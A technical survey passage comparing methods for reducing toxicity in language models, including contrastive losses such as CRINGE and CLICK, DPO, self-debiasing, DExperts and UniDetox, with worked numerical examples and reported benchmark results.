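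## Contrasting toxic samples with acceptable ones

The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of a toxic token without specifying a replacement, so much of that probability can go to another insult. A contrastive loss rewards the model for giving acceptable text a higher probability than toxic text. Training then shifts probability from the toxic text to the acceptable text.

Researchers have compared toxic samples with acceptable ones using single tokens, whole continuations, internal representations and perplexities. The choice affects which words the training changes and when it stops changing them. Each method also needs acceptable text, and the source of that text can matter as much as the formula used to compare the samples.

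### Single tokens

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, start from text that someone has labeled toxic, with no acceptable version beside it. Jiang and colleagues had already compared unwanted tokens with the correct next token, but a toxic text doesn't supply a correct token. CRINGE takes a substitute from the model itself. At each position in the toxic text, it looks up the k tokens that the model considers most likely, leaves out the toxic one and draws one of the others according to their probabilities. If s⁻ is the toxic token's logit and s⁺ is the drawn token's logit, the loss is

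log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Training lowers the toxic token's logit and raises the drawn token's logit by the same amount, p⁻ / (p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ is the probability of the toxic token and p⁺ that of the drawn token. This amount never reaches zero, but it falls to 0.01 when the drawn token is 99 times as likely as the toxic one.

The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the logits, again for the prompt "Shut up, you complete", which the training text continues with "idiot".

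| | idiot | moron | stranger | mystery | Either insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Unlikelihood | 38% | 42% | 13% | 6% | 80% |
| CRINGE, drawing "moron" | 31% | 53% | 10% | 5% | 84% |
| CRINGE, drawing "stranger" | 32% | 32% | 30% | 6% | 64% |

CRINGE works well when it draws "stranger", but it draws "moron" 62.5% of the time because that is the most likely alternative. Averaged over all possible draws, the chance of an insult after one step is 77%, only slightly lower than with unlikelihood. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives.

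CRINGE also pushes rare tokens down harder than unlikelihood does. If an insult has a probability of 2% and the alternative token drawn for comparison has 3%, CRINGE pushes the insult's logit down by 0.40, compared with 0.02 for unlikelihood. But CRINGE does this for every token in a toxic reply, including the harmless ones. A harmless word with a probability of 95% is pushed down by 0.98 when the alternative has 2%, and ordinary training on acceptable text has to undo that.

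Repeating the procedure can correct bad draws. Adolphs and colleagues first train the model on labeled examples, using cross-entropy for acceptable replies and CRINGE for toxic ones. The model then writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them, and the next round of training uses both the old and new examples. If the first round made "moron" more likely, the model will write it more often, and the classifier can flag it.

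They tested this on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, using toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts. The table gives the share of safe replies according to two classifiers. The first also labeled the replies for CRINGE's second round, and the other is Perspective.

| Model | Safe, first classifier | Safe, Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% |
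| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The one-round result is the fairest comparison with unlikelihood because both models learned from the same examples. CRINGE cut the share of unsafe replies by more than half according to both classifiers. The two models did equally well on ordinary conversation, measured by word overlap with human replies. Adolphs and colleagues don't report a second round for unlikelihood, although Welleck and colleagues had originally applied that loss to a model's own output. With a second round, unlikelihood might also have achieved some of the improvement from 94.5% to 99.9%.

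A safe reply can still be a poor one. For example, the final CRINGE model answered one obscene comment by expressing sympathy, asking about pets and mentioning its cat.

CRINGE also avoided contradictions in conversation better than unlikelihood did. After one round, 95.3% of its replies were consistent, compared with 92.3% for unlikelihood. The two performed almost equally on a broader collection of conversations with user feedback.

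### Whole continuations

Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *CLICK*, compare the probabilities of two complete continuations of the same prompt. Their loss is

max(0, γ + log P(toxic) − log P(acceptable))

Zheng and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on acceptable text. Once the acceptable continuation's log-probability exceeds the toxic one's by at least the margin γ, this loss is zero for that pair and has no further effect. They use a margin of 20 for toxicity, which means that the acceptable continuation must become about 485 million times as likely as the toxic one. Because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, an average ratio of about 2.7 per token is enough in texts of 20 tokens.

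The model writes 20 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier sorts them. CLICK then pairs each toxic continuation with the most likely acceptable one that is still less likely than the toxic one. Suppose that six continuations of "My neighbour is a complete" have these invented log-probabilities:

| Rank | Continuation | Label | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stranger to me | Acceptable | −6 |
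| 2 | idiot and a liar | Toxic | −9 |
| 3 | moron who shouts | Toxic | −10 |
| 4 | mystery to the whole street | Acceptable | −12 |
| 5 | waste of space, frankly | Toxic | −15 |
| 6 | mystery door of the | Acceptable | −25 |

The pairs are ranks 2 and 4, ranks 3 and 4, and ranks 5 and 6. For the first pair, the loss is 20 − 9 + 12 = 23. If training raises "mystery to the whole street" to −11 and lowers "idiot and a liar" to −24, the loss falls to 7. The loss reaches zero when the toxic continuation falls to −31.

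Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. An acceptable continuation that is already more likely than the toxic one, such as rank 1, doesn't need a higher probability, and the model could overfit to it. A very unlikely continuation is often badly written, so raising its probability could make the model less fluent. The rule can still select a badly written continuation. In the example, "waste of space, frankly" is paired with nonsense because no better acceptable continuation ranks below it. If every acceptable continuation is more likely than the toxic one, CLICK uses the least likely of them.

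Comparing whole texts also protects harmless words. If both continuations begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out. Where the texts first differ, the loss lowers the toxic token's logit by 1, raises the acceptable token's by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. In the earlier example, a step that compares "idiot" with "stranger" lowers the chance of an insult from 85% to 59%.

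After that point, CLICK pushes down the logit of each token in the toxic text by 1 − p, as gradient ascent does. This was a disadvantage for single flagged tokens, but it is an advantage when the label covers a whole text. A harmless word with a probability of 95% gets a push of only 0.05, while an insult with a probability of 9% gets 0.91. Under unlikelihood, the word would get 0.95 and the insult 0.09. The margin keeps CLICK from pushing down rare tokens forever.

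### CLICK's test on adversarial dialogue

Zheng and colleagues tested CLICK using BlenderBot and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which people deliberately provoked chatbots. Each model wrote 25 replies per prompt. In the table, diversity is the number of distinct word pairs in the replies, adjusted for length. Director adds a classifier to the model itself and uses it to adjust token probabilities during generation.

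| Method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.92 | 0.40 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.93 | 0.26 |
| CLICK | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| CLICK, random pairs | 0.105 | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| CLICK, any less likely partner | 0.105 | 6.87 | 0.50 |
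| CLICK, least likely partner | 0.200 | 7.37 | 0.52 |

CLICK had by far the lowest toxicity probability. Its replies had almost the same perplexity as those from unlikelihood training and were more varied. Crowd workers also judged its replies less toxic than those of the competing methods and about equally fluent. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

Unlikelihood and CRINGE did no better than clean fine-tuning, which uses no toxic examples. With 1,299 test prompts, the differences among the three methods are small enough to be due to chance.

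The pairing rule accounts for little of CLICK's advantage. Random pairs already bring toxicity probability down to 0.105, and the rule lowers it further to 0.084, though part of that drop could be chance. The rule mainly helps by avoiding bad pairs, since always choosing the least likely acceptable continuation more than doubled toxicity probability and raised output perplexity. Pairing mattered more in a test on repetition, where 7% of three-word sequences were repeats with CLICK's rule and 23% with random pairs.

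CLICK's larger advantage may come from its training examples. It was trained on replies that BlenderBot had written, labeled by the same classifier that later scored the test replies. Unlikelihood and CRINGE were apparently trained on the toxic replies already in the data set. Unlikelihood has little effect on replies that the model would rarely write anyway, because it pushes a token's score down in proportion to the token's probability. Zheng and colleagues didn't train all three methods on the same self-generated replies, so their results don't show how much the loss itself contributes.

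The settings may also have favored CLICK. For unlikelihood, Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and chose 0.1. For CRINGE they tried weights only up to 0.3, although Adolphs and colleagues had tried only weights of 0.5 or more in their safety test. Unlikelihood was far more effective in the repetition test, which used results from earlier papers. It reduced repeated three-word sequences from 65% to 13%. CLICK reduced them further, to 7%, but raised perplexity on a test set of Wikipedia articles more, to 31.80 compared with 28.57 for unlikelihood. So unlikelihood's near-zero effect on adversarial dialogue is probably due more to that setup than to the loss in general.

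A second round of CLICK lowered toxicity probability from 0.084 to 0.056 but raised output perplexity from 6.48 to 7.71. Larger margins and weights also reduced toxicity but made the output somewhat less fluent. Zheng and colleagues chose a margin of 20 and a weight of 0.5, the largest values they tried, so stronger settings might reduce toxicity further.

### Why CRINGE scores 99.9% in one test and fails in the other

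CRINGE's own test and CLICK's test used the same chatbot but differed in almost everything else. This may explain why 99.9% of CRINGE's replies were safe in the first test, while its toxicity probability was 0.437 in the second.

| | Adolphs and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Toxic Wikipedia comments | Conversations meant to provoke a chatbot |
| Replies per prompt | One, from beam search | 25, from nucleus sampling |
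| Failure | The reply is unsafe | At least one of 25 replies is toxic |
| Classifier | One from an earlier study, with Perspective as a check | One trained on the adversarial conversations |
| CRINGE weights tried | 0.5 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Because toxicity probability is measured over 25 replies, a score of 0.437 corresponds to an average risk of only 2.3% per reply if every prompt is equally risky. CRINGE could therefore have produced safe replies about 97.7% of the time in the test where it seems to fail. The true figure is probably lower, because the risk usually varies between prompts.

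Beam search also hides rare failures, because it keeps several likely partial replies at each step (ten in this test) and returns only the reply with the highest score. A toxic reply that the model would write once in 50 samples will seldom score highest. A developer whose chatbot samples its replies should therefore give more weight to the test with 25 samples.

The prompts also differ in difficulty. Toxic comments are openly hostile, and a standard expression of sympathy is a safe answer to almost all of them. People who set out to provoke a chatbot can ask polite questions, such as whether it likes people of all races, that invite a prejudiced answer. Adolphs and colleagues included adversarial conversations in CRINGE's training data, but they didn't test on them.

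Zheng and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels only 82.1% of the time. It may flag some harmless replies, and with 25 replies per prompt, one false alarm is enough to make the prompt count as a failure. CLICK had an advantage because it trained on the same classifier's judgments and could learn to avoid the classifier's false alarms. The crowd workers' ratings suggest CLICK's improvement is real, but they can't confirm its size.

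The two tests also use different baselines. Adolphs and colleagues compared CRINGE with an unmodified model, so some of the rise from 59.4% to 94.5% may come from imitating acceptable replies. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a model already trained on such replies and found almost no further improvement.

### Internal representations

CMD, the method that cleans a prompt before continuing it, uses a contrastive loss on the vectors a model computes internally. Tang and colleagues compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A loss of this kind typically has the form

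−log [ exp(cos(h, g)/τ) / (exp(cos(h, g)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(h, tⱼ)/τ)) ]

Here h is the representation being trained, g represents an acceptable continuation and the tⱼ represent toxic ones. Training moves h toward g and away from the tⱼ. Tang and colleagues set both the temperature τ and the loss's weight to 1.

Suppose there is one toxic continuation, and h has a similarity of 0.6 to the acceptable one and 0.5 to the toxic one. The loss is 0.64. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.40. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the lowest possible loss is 0.13, reached when h points in the same direction as g and directly away from the toxic representation.

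CMD's contrastive loss contains no token probabilities. Separating the representations can make toxic tokens less likely, because the model computes its logits from such vectors, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. CRINGE and CLICK act directly on logits and probabilities. With CMD, the model still has to learn which words to write from the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Tang and colleagues trained models with and without the contrastive loss. They report that the loss significantly reduced toxicity and slightly affected text quality. They show the result in a chart without listing the values.

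Another comparison also suggests that cleaning the prompt isn't enough. In it, GPT-2 XL without CMD training continued prompts that separate tools had already cleaned. These prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the prompts that the CMD model cleaned itself. Yet the toxicity probability was 2.89% for GPT-2 XL and 0.32% for the CMD model. Training must therefore have changed how the model continues clean prompts. The contrastive loss may explain part of this change, but so may the accepted continuations in CMD's training data.

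### Perplexities around a prototype

*Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2024; presented at ACL 2025) compares sets of sentences that say roughly the same thing. Klein and Nabi took acceptable sentences from SafeNLP, a variant of ToxiGen, and had an uncensored version of the chatbot Vicuna-13B paraphrase each one several times. For the toxic set, they prompted the model to paraphrase the same sentence "in a very toxic way". Because the two sets match closely in meaning, the model being trained should learn the difference in tone rather than avoid a topic.

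The average perplexity of the acceptable paraphrases serves as a prototype, c. Each sentence x gets a score for how close its perplexity is to the prototype:

s(x) = (1/τ) · exp(−|perplexity(x) − c|)

The loss is then

−log [ Σ s(acceptable) / (Σ s(acceptable) + α Σ s(toxic)) ]

Suppose two acceptable sentences have perplexities of 10 and 12, so the prototype is 11, and a toxic sentence has a perplexity of 13. With α = 1, the loss is 0.17. If training raises the toxic sentence's perplexity to 16, the loss falls to 0.009. A toxic sentence a few units from the prototype therefore hardly affects training.

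In the formula, the factor 1/τ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels out, although Klein and Nabi describe τ as a temperature that influences learning. The loss also treats perplexities above and below the prototype alike. A toxic sentence with a perplexity of 9 gives the same loss of 0.17 as one with 13, and training can lower the loss for the first sentence by making it even more likely.

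This second property probably did little harm in the tests, because toxic text usually started above the prototype. Before training, Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 3.03 on clean validation sentences and 5.04 on toxic ones. Training raised these to 3.59 and 7.94. A model that has seen a lot of abusive text could start with some toxic sentences below the prototype, so a developer should check for this before using the loss.

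In the main test, each model continued hateful sentences from SafeNLP at a temperature of 0.1, and the HateBERT classifier evaluated the continuations. Similarity is again cosine similarity.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 58.9% → 36.6% | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.9% → 11.4% | 0.84 → 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% → 4.3% | 0.48 → 0.40 |

Mistral's result is the most convincing, because its toxicity fell sharply while its continuations stayed nearly as close to the prompt as before. Llama 2's toxicity fell the most, but the model often repeated the hateful prompt before this training, so part of the improvement comes from no longer copying. Its similarity to the prompt after training was also only 0.24, and Klein and Nabi associate values of 0.3 or less with off-topic and degenerate text. For the instruction-trained version of Mistral,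 toxicity fell from 26.9% to 2.8%.

Mistral's scores on general tasks changed little. Accuracy fell from 35% to 34% on grade-school mathematics and stayed at 80% on commonsense questions about the physical world. The largest drop was on trivia questions, from 71% to 68%.

Klein and Nabi also tested each half of the comparison alone. Training Mistral only to predict the acceptable sentences raised toxicity from 33.1% to 65.1%, because the model copied more of its prompts. Training it only to avoid the toxic sentences lowered toxicity to zero, but the model produced strings of single characters. With one acceptable and one toxic sentence per comparison, toxicity was 17.2% and varied widely between training runs. The full method used between one and five acceptable sentences and between five and eight toxic ones, depending on the model.

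### Rewriting a user's text

Some systems rewrite a user's toxic message instead of continuing it. A model trained for this task often copies its input, including the insult. An unlikelihood loss on the copy also penalizes the harmless words that the rewrite should keep. *COUNT* (Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues, 2023) compares the copy with a human rewrite of the same message, which focuses training on the words that differ. In tests by Tang and colleagues, COUNT scored 69.7 out of 100 for word overlap with human rewrites from ParaDetox, while a model trained without the comparison scored 64.5.

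Klein and Nabi's trained models can also rewrite text to make it less toxic. When one of them rewrote the output of an ordinary Mistral 7B, 9.9% of the results were toxic, compared with 24.1% for an untrained rewriter.

### Direct preference optimization

Self-Reflective Detoxification uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares whole texts, as CLICK does. CLICK's loss depends on the current gap between the log-probabilities of the acceptable and toxic texts, while DPO's depends on how much that gap has changed since training began. If the acceptable text is already far more likely than the toxic one, CLICK doesn't widen the gap further, but DPO does.

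DPO also has no fixed stopping point. In the CLICK example, "idiot and a liar" started at −9 and "mystery to the whole street" at −12. Once they reach −24 and −11, the gap has moved by 16 in favor of the acceptable text. With a scaling factor β of 0.1, DPO's push is then about a third of its initial strength, and it keeps weakening as the gap grows. CLICK would still push at full strength at these scores and would stop abruptly when the gap reached the margin.

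Klein and Nabi compared their loss with three preference methods, DPO, PPO and SimPO, on Mistral 7B. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, and its reward here came from a hate-speech classifier. SimPO resembles DPO but uses average log-probabilities and needs no copy of the original model.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Variation between runs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Perplexity | 4.3% | ± 1.0 | 1 |
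| DPO | 7.4% | ± 3.0 | 2.3 times as long |
| PPO | 13.9% | ± 3.7 | 4 times as long |
| SimPO | 28.3% | ± 2.9 | 3.5 times as long |

Contrastive Perplexity did best on average, but its lead over DPO is about as large as DPO's variation between runs. Its advantage in training time is clearer.

The source of the training pairs made a large difference in the 2026 results from Zhang, Jiang and Zou. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had a toxic share of 13.7% after training on its own pairs and 33.6% after training on human rewrites, presumably with the same DPO loss. Pairs generated by ChatGPT did little better than the human rewrites, at 30.7%. The model's own pairs matched the test prompts more closely, but the range across the three sources is still far larger than the gap between DPO and Contrastive Perplexity. A developer with a limited budget will therefore probably gain more from better pairs than from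 a different contrastive loss.

Some outputs were still very toxic after DPO. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs it had generated halved the share of toxic outputs, but the average toxicity score of the 50 most toxic outputs fell only from 0.90 to 0.79. Perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44. This increase may not mean the text got worse, because 1.85 is low enough to suggest repetitive output, and training on the human rewrites raised perplexity to a similar level, 4.57.

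A weakness of DPO's formula is that it rewards only a wider gap, so the probability of the acceptable text can fall as long as that of the toxic text falls faster. In the earlier example, doubling the probability of the rewrite and halving that of the toxic original gave a loss of 0.22. Halving the rewrite's probability and dividing the original's by eight gives the same loss, but the probability that both texts lose goes to texts outside the comparison, possibly including new insults.

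CLICK's contrastive term has the same weakness, but its cross-entropy loss on acceptable text counteracts it. A developer using DPO can likewise add a cross-entropy loss on the rewrites. Recording the log-probabilities of rewrites and toxic originals separately during training also helps, because the loss alone can't show whether the rewrites are becoming less likely.

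## Steering generation with toxic predictions, and training on the result

All the losses described so far change the model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and adjust the next-word probabilities during generation, which helps when the model is too large to retrain or belongs to another company. Several methods do this by predicting how a toxic text would continue and making those words less likely. Developers can then train other models on the resulting text.

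### Asking for toxic text in order to avoid it

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) first tested whether language models recognize toxicity without being trained to do so. In this test, which they call self-diagnosis, they put a text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 3% and "No" 1%, the model's estimated probability that the text contains a threat is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

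Schick and colleagues tested the models on six attributes that Perspective measures, including toxicity, threats and profanity. For each attribute, they used the 10,000 GPT-2 texts that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. Averaged over the attributes, GPT-2 XL's answers matched Perspective's ratings on 72.7% of the texts, and those of the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, matched on 87.3%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The test favored the models because it left out many borderline texts and because the researchers used 2,000 labeled examples to choose the cutoff for a "yes". In the later test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-2 XL missed most of the toxic comments.

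Self-debiasing applies this knowledge during generation. The program runs the model twice at each step, once on the ordinary prompt and once with a sentence in front of it, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". If p is a word's ordinary probability and p_toxic its probability after the toxic request, the program multiplies p by

exp(λ · (p − p_toxic)) if p_toxic is larger than p, and by 1 otherwise

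It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The decay constant λ sets the strength.

Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.20 normally and 0.35 after the toxic request. The difference is −0.15, and with λ = 10 the factor is exp(−1.5), or 0.22. If no other word is scaled down, the probability of "idiot" falls from 0.20 to 0.053. With λ = 50 the factor would be 0.0006, but Schick and colleagues never let it drop below 0.01, which keeps perplexity finite.

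The factor depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so it does little to suppress rare insults. If the toxic request raises an insult's probability from 0.1% to 2%, the word becomes 20 times as likely, but the factor at λ = 10 is still 0.83. The factor also does little to suppress words that are already very likely, because the toxic request can't raise their probability much further. In one printed example, the prompt quotes a man cursing at a woman, and GPT-2 XL repeats the same death threat with and without self-debiasing.

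It may seem simpler to ask the model for clean text. Schick and colleagues give three reasons against it:

- Language models of the time often misunderstood negation.
- Starting from toxic requests makes it easy to combine several attributes. The program computes the difference for each attribute and uses the most negative one.
- A text introduced as "not racist" is probably about race or could pass for racist, so the request changes the subject.

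Later results support their caution. When Lu and colleagues put a long instruction to avoid harmful, racist and sexist content before GPT-2 XL's prompts, the toxicity probability rose from 41% to 45%.

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on the "challenging" prompts, with one continuation per prompt from beam search. Validation perplexity is for Wikipedia text.

| GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Average over six attributes | Validation perplexity |
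|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| DAPT on 10,000 documents | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

Crowd workers rated continuations of 100 of these prompts, with λ = 100. They found 39.0% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 19.7% of the self-debiased ones. Perspective flagged more of both, 69% and 31%, but the relative reduction was similar. The workers rated 83% of the ordinary continuations fluent and 87% of the self-debiased ones, so the rise in perplexity did not come with lower fluency ratings.

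*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later reported a less favorable result, in which self-debiasing with λ = 10 raised GPT-2 Large's output perplexity on the "challenging" prompts from 6.9 to 14.3. Validation perplexity on Wikipedia articles could easily miss this damage, because the articles seldom contain words that a toxic request makes more likely. Self-debiasing also cut the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 samples from 97.6% to 39.4%. That is a much larger effect than the original test suggests, especially since a single toxic sample is enough to count against the method. The difference between beam search and random sampling may explain part of the gap.

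### Experts and anti-experts

Self-debiasing depends on how well the model understands the toxic request. DExperts, the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, instead trains two more models on online comments. The anti-expert learns from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert from 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. At each step, the program combines the logits of all three models:

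new logit = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. This multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α and rescales the results. Liu and colleagues set α to 2.

The table uses the earlier prompt "My neighbour is a complete", with invented logits for the expert and anti-expert.

| Token | Base logit | Expert | Anti-expert | New logit | Probability before | After |
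|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| mystery | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| idiot | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 9.0% | 0.6% |

The insult nearly disappears, but "mystery" also loses half its probability, because the expert and the anti-expert assign different probabilities to "stranger". Any difference between the two models' predictions changes the output, even if it has nothing to do with toxicity.

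For this reason, the program first uses nucleus sampling to keep only the base model's likely tokens, and then adds the other logits. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "purple", with a base logit of −5 and so a probability of 0.06%. Neither comment model has seen the word in this position, so their logits for it, 0 and −5, are unreliable. The new logit would be −5 + 2 · 5 = 5, making "purple" the most likely token, at 87%. Nucleus sampling prevents this by removing "purple" first.

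Because DExperts uses ratios of probabilities, it suppresses the rare insults that self-debiasing misses. If the anti-expert assigns a word 20 times the probability that the expert does, DExperts divides the word's probability by 400 before rescaling, however rare the word is.

The tests used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and GPT-2 Large as the base model. "Variety" is the number of distinct three-word sequences, adjusted for length.

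| Method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, smallest GPT-2 as both experts | 11.8% | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, GPT-2 Large as both experts | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |

GeDi, a 2020 method, uses a language model trained to write text of a given class, toxic or non-toxic. It applies Bayes' rule to compute how likely each possible next token is to make the text toxic.

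In the version with only an anti-expert, the base model takes the expert's place in the formula. This version removes most of the toxicity, while generating text with the expert alone hardly reduces it. But the anti-expert was trained on comments and the base model on web pages, so subtracting the anti-expert also pushes the output away from anything that sounds like a comment. Adding an expert trained on clean comments cancels much of this unrelated difference, which probably explains why it lowers perplexity from 52 to 32.

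Human raters compared randomly chosen continuations for 120 prompts. They judged DExperts and GPT-2 equally fluent, and picked DExperts as less toxic only 10% more often than they picked GPT-2. This gap is much smaller than the one between 52.0% and 12.8%, which reflect the worst of 25 continuations.

DExperts can reduce toxicity with much less toxic data than the original training set contained. When Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on only 40,960 tokens each, about 650 comments, the method still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Training took around three minutes on one graphics card. A developer could therefore train an anti-expert on a few hundred examples of what a particular community considers abusive.

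DExperts also works on a model that the developer can't download. Through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, Liu and colleagues reduced the toxicity probability of Ada, a version of GPT-3, from 51.5% to 11.1%. The models must share a vocabulary because the program adds their logits token by token. Other teams have since measured smaller benefits and larger drawbacks for DExperts.

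### A toxic model made from the model's own text

The anti-expert's training data can also be self-generated. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, GPT-2 Large continued the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts under many sampling settings, producing 130,000 documents. The smallest GPT-2 was trained on all of them and then wrote toxic text even after ordinary creative-writing prompts, with an average toxicity score of 0.59. Perspective had scored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, but no classifier sorted the documents.

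Before building this model, the researchers checked whether narrower sampling would be enough. On the writing prompts, excluding the tokens that make up the least likely 10% of GPT-2's probability reduced toxicity. On toxic prompts, narrower sampling increased toxicity because toxic tokens are among the most likely continuations.

Their steering rule is harsher than DExperts'. It keeps the original model's k most likely tokens, then sets their probabilities using only the toxic model's logits with the sign reversed. The formula also has a weight for the original model's logits, but the researchers set it to zero. Suppose the toxic model's logits are 1 for "stranger", 0.5 for "mystery" and 2 for "idiot". The new probabilities are 33%, 55% and 12%. "Idiot" is the least likely of the three, but its probability has risen from 9% to 12% because the original model's low logit for it no longer counts.

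The rule still reduced toxicity on average. With k = 10, the mean score fell from 0.22 to 0.14 on the writing prompts and from 0.49 to 0.26 on the toxic ones. The variety of words and word pairs rose by more than half on the writing prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of good quality. The increase could equally come from incoherent text, since the rule ignores how likely each candidate was. They report no output perplexity or human ratings for the steered text, and one of the examples they selected, "This week has reminded white folks everywhere", breaks off before it makes sense.

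*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids storing a second model. Its anti-expert is the base model with 100 trained vectors in front of the prompt. For GPT-2 Large, these vectors add 128,000 parameters to the model's 774 million. The method saves memory but little computation, because the model still has to produce two predictions for every token.

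Niu and colleagues combine probabilities instead of logits, as P + 5(P − P_toxic), and set negative results to zero. A token therefore becomes impossible if its probability under the toxic version is at least 20% higher than P. Toxicity probability was 11.5% and output perplexity was 27.54. Both are better than the DExperts numbers, but Niu and colleagues copied those from the 2021 paper, which used an older version of Perspective.

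In their tests, small anti-experts steered large models badly, and using the same model as the anti-expert worked best. Liu and colleagues had found that size made almost no difference. Their use of an expert may also explain this discrepancy. When a small expert and a small anti-expert make the same mistakes, subtracting one's predictions from the other's cancels those mistakes. Without an expert, the difference between the large model and the small anti-expert includes everything the small one does worse.

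### Turning the steering into training text

Steering slows down every request. UniDetox, the 2025 method by Lu and colleagues, steers a model only once, to write a small training set, and then fine-tunes other models on that text with ordinary cross-entropy. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech, so that it becomes toxic.
2. Have the original and the toxic copy write 640 texts together, each up to 256 tokens long and without a prompt.
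3. Fine-tune the target model on these texts.

In the second step, the program keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the original model. It then samples each token in proportion to its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the toxic copy. If the toxic copy gives "stranger" 30%, "mystery" 20% and "idiot" 50%, while the original gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the ratios are 2.22, 1.23 and 0.18. After rescaling, "idiot" has a probability of 5%.

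Lu and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning on such text should work. Let τ be the change in the weights that toxic training caused. For small changes,

log p_original(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p_original(x)

The left side is the score that the steering favors. The right side measures how far a training step on text x would move the weights against the toxic direction. Training on text with a high score therefore partly reverses the toxic training. The approximation covers only the model that wrote the text, so experiments are needed to determine whether the effect carries over to other models.

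The table shows the results on ToxiGen prompts, with toxicity probability measured by Perspective. All the texts came from GPT-2 XL. "Variety" counts distinct word pairs.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Same, for disability | MMLU accuracy | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% → 25% | 26% → 16% | 32.1% → 31.4% | 0.43 → 0.37 |
| OPT-6.7B | 68% → 13% | 67% → 6% | 34.4% → 30.2% | 0.41 → 0.27 |
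| Falcon-7B | 44% → 17% | 35% → 10% | 39.3% → 34.0% | 0.43 → 0.23 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 42% → 14% | 27% → 9% | 41.7% → 36.3% | 0.42 → 0.24 |

The hate speech used to make the copy toxic did not include disability, so the effect extends to a new subject. It also extends to models with different vocabularies, whereas DExperts needs a separate anti-expert for each. On Falcon, however, steering with a toxic model during generation reached 11%, lower than UniDetox, although Lu and colleagues say their method did best on all the larger models.

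The drops in MMLU accuracy are considerable, because guessing alone gets 25%. LLaMA2's margin over guessing shrank by about a third and OPT's by nearly half. Fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps with eight texts per step, so each model trained on the same 640 texts about 37 times. Many of the detoxifying texts read like news reports, and the printed samples suggest that the models picked up this style. After training, GPT-2 XL and OPT both continued a sentence about bisexuality with "That is the sentiment behind a new study released Wednesday", and the words that followed were also the same. Part of the drop in toxicity may come from the models learning to write like a newspaper.

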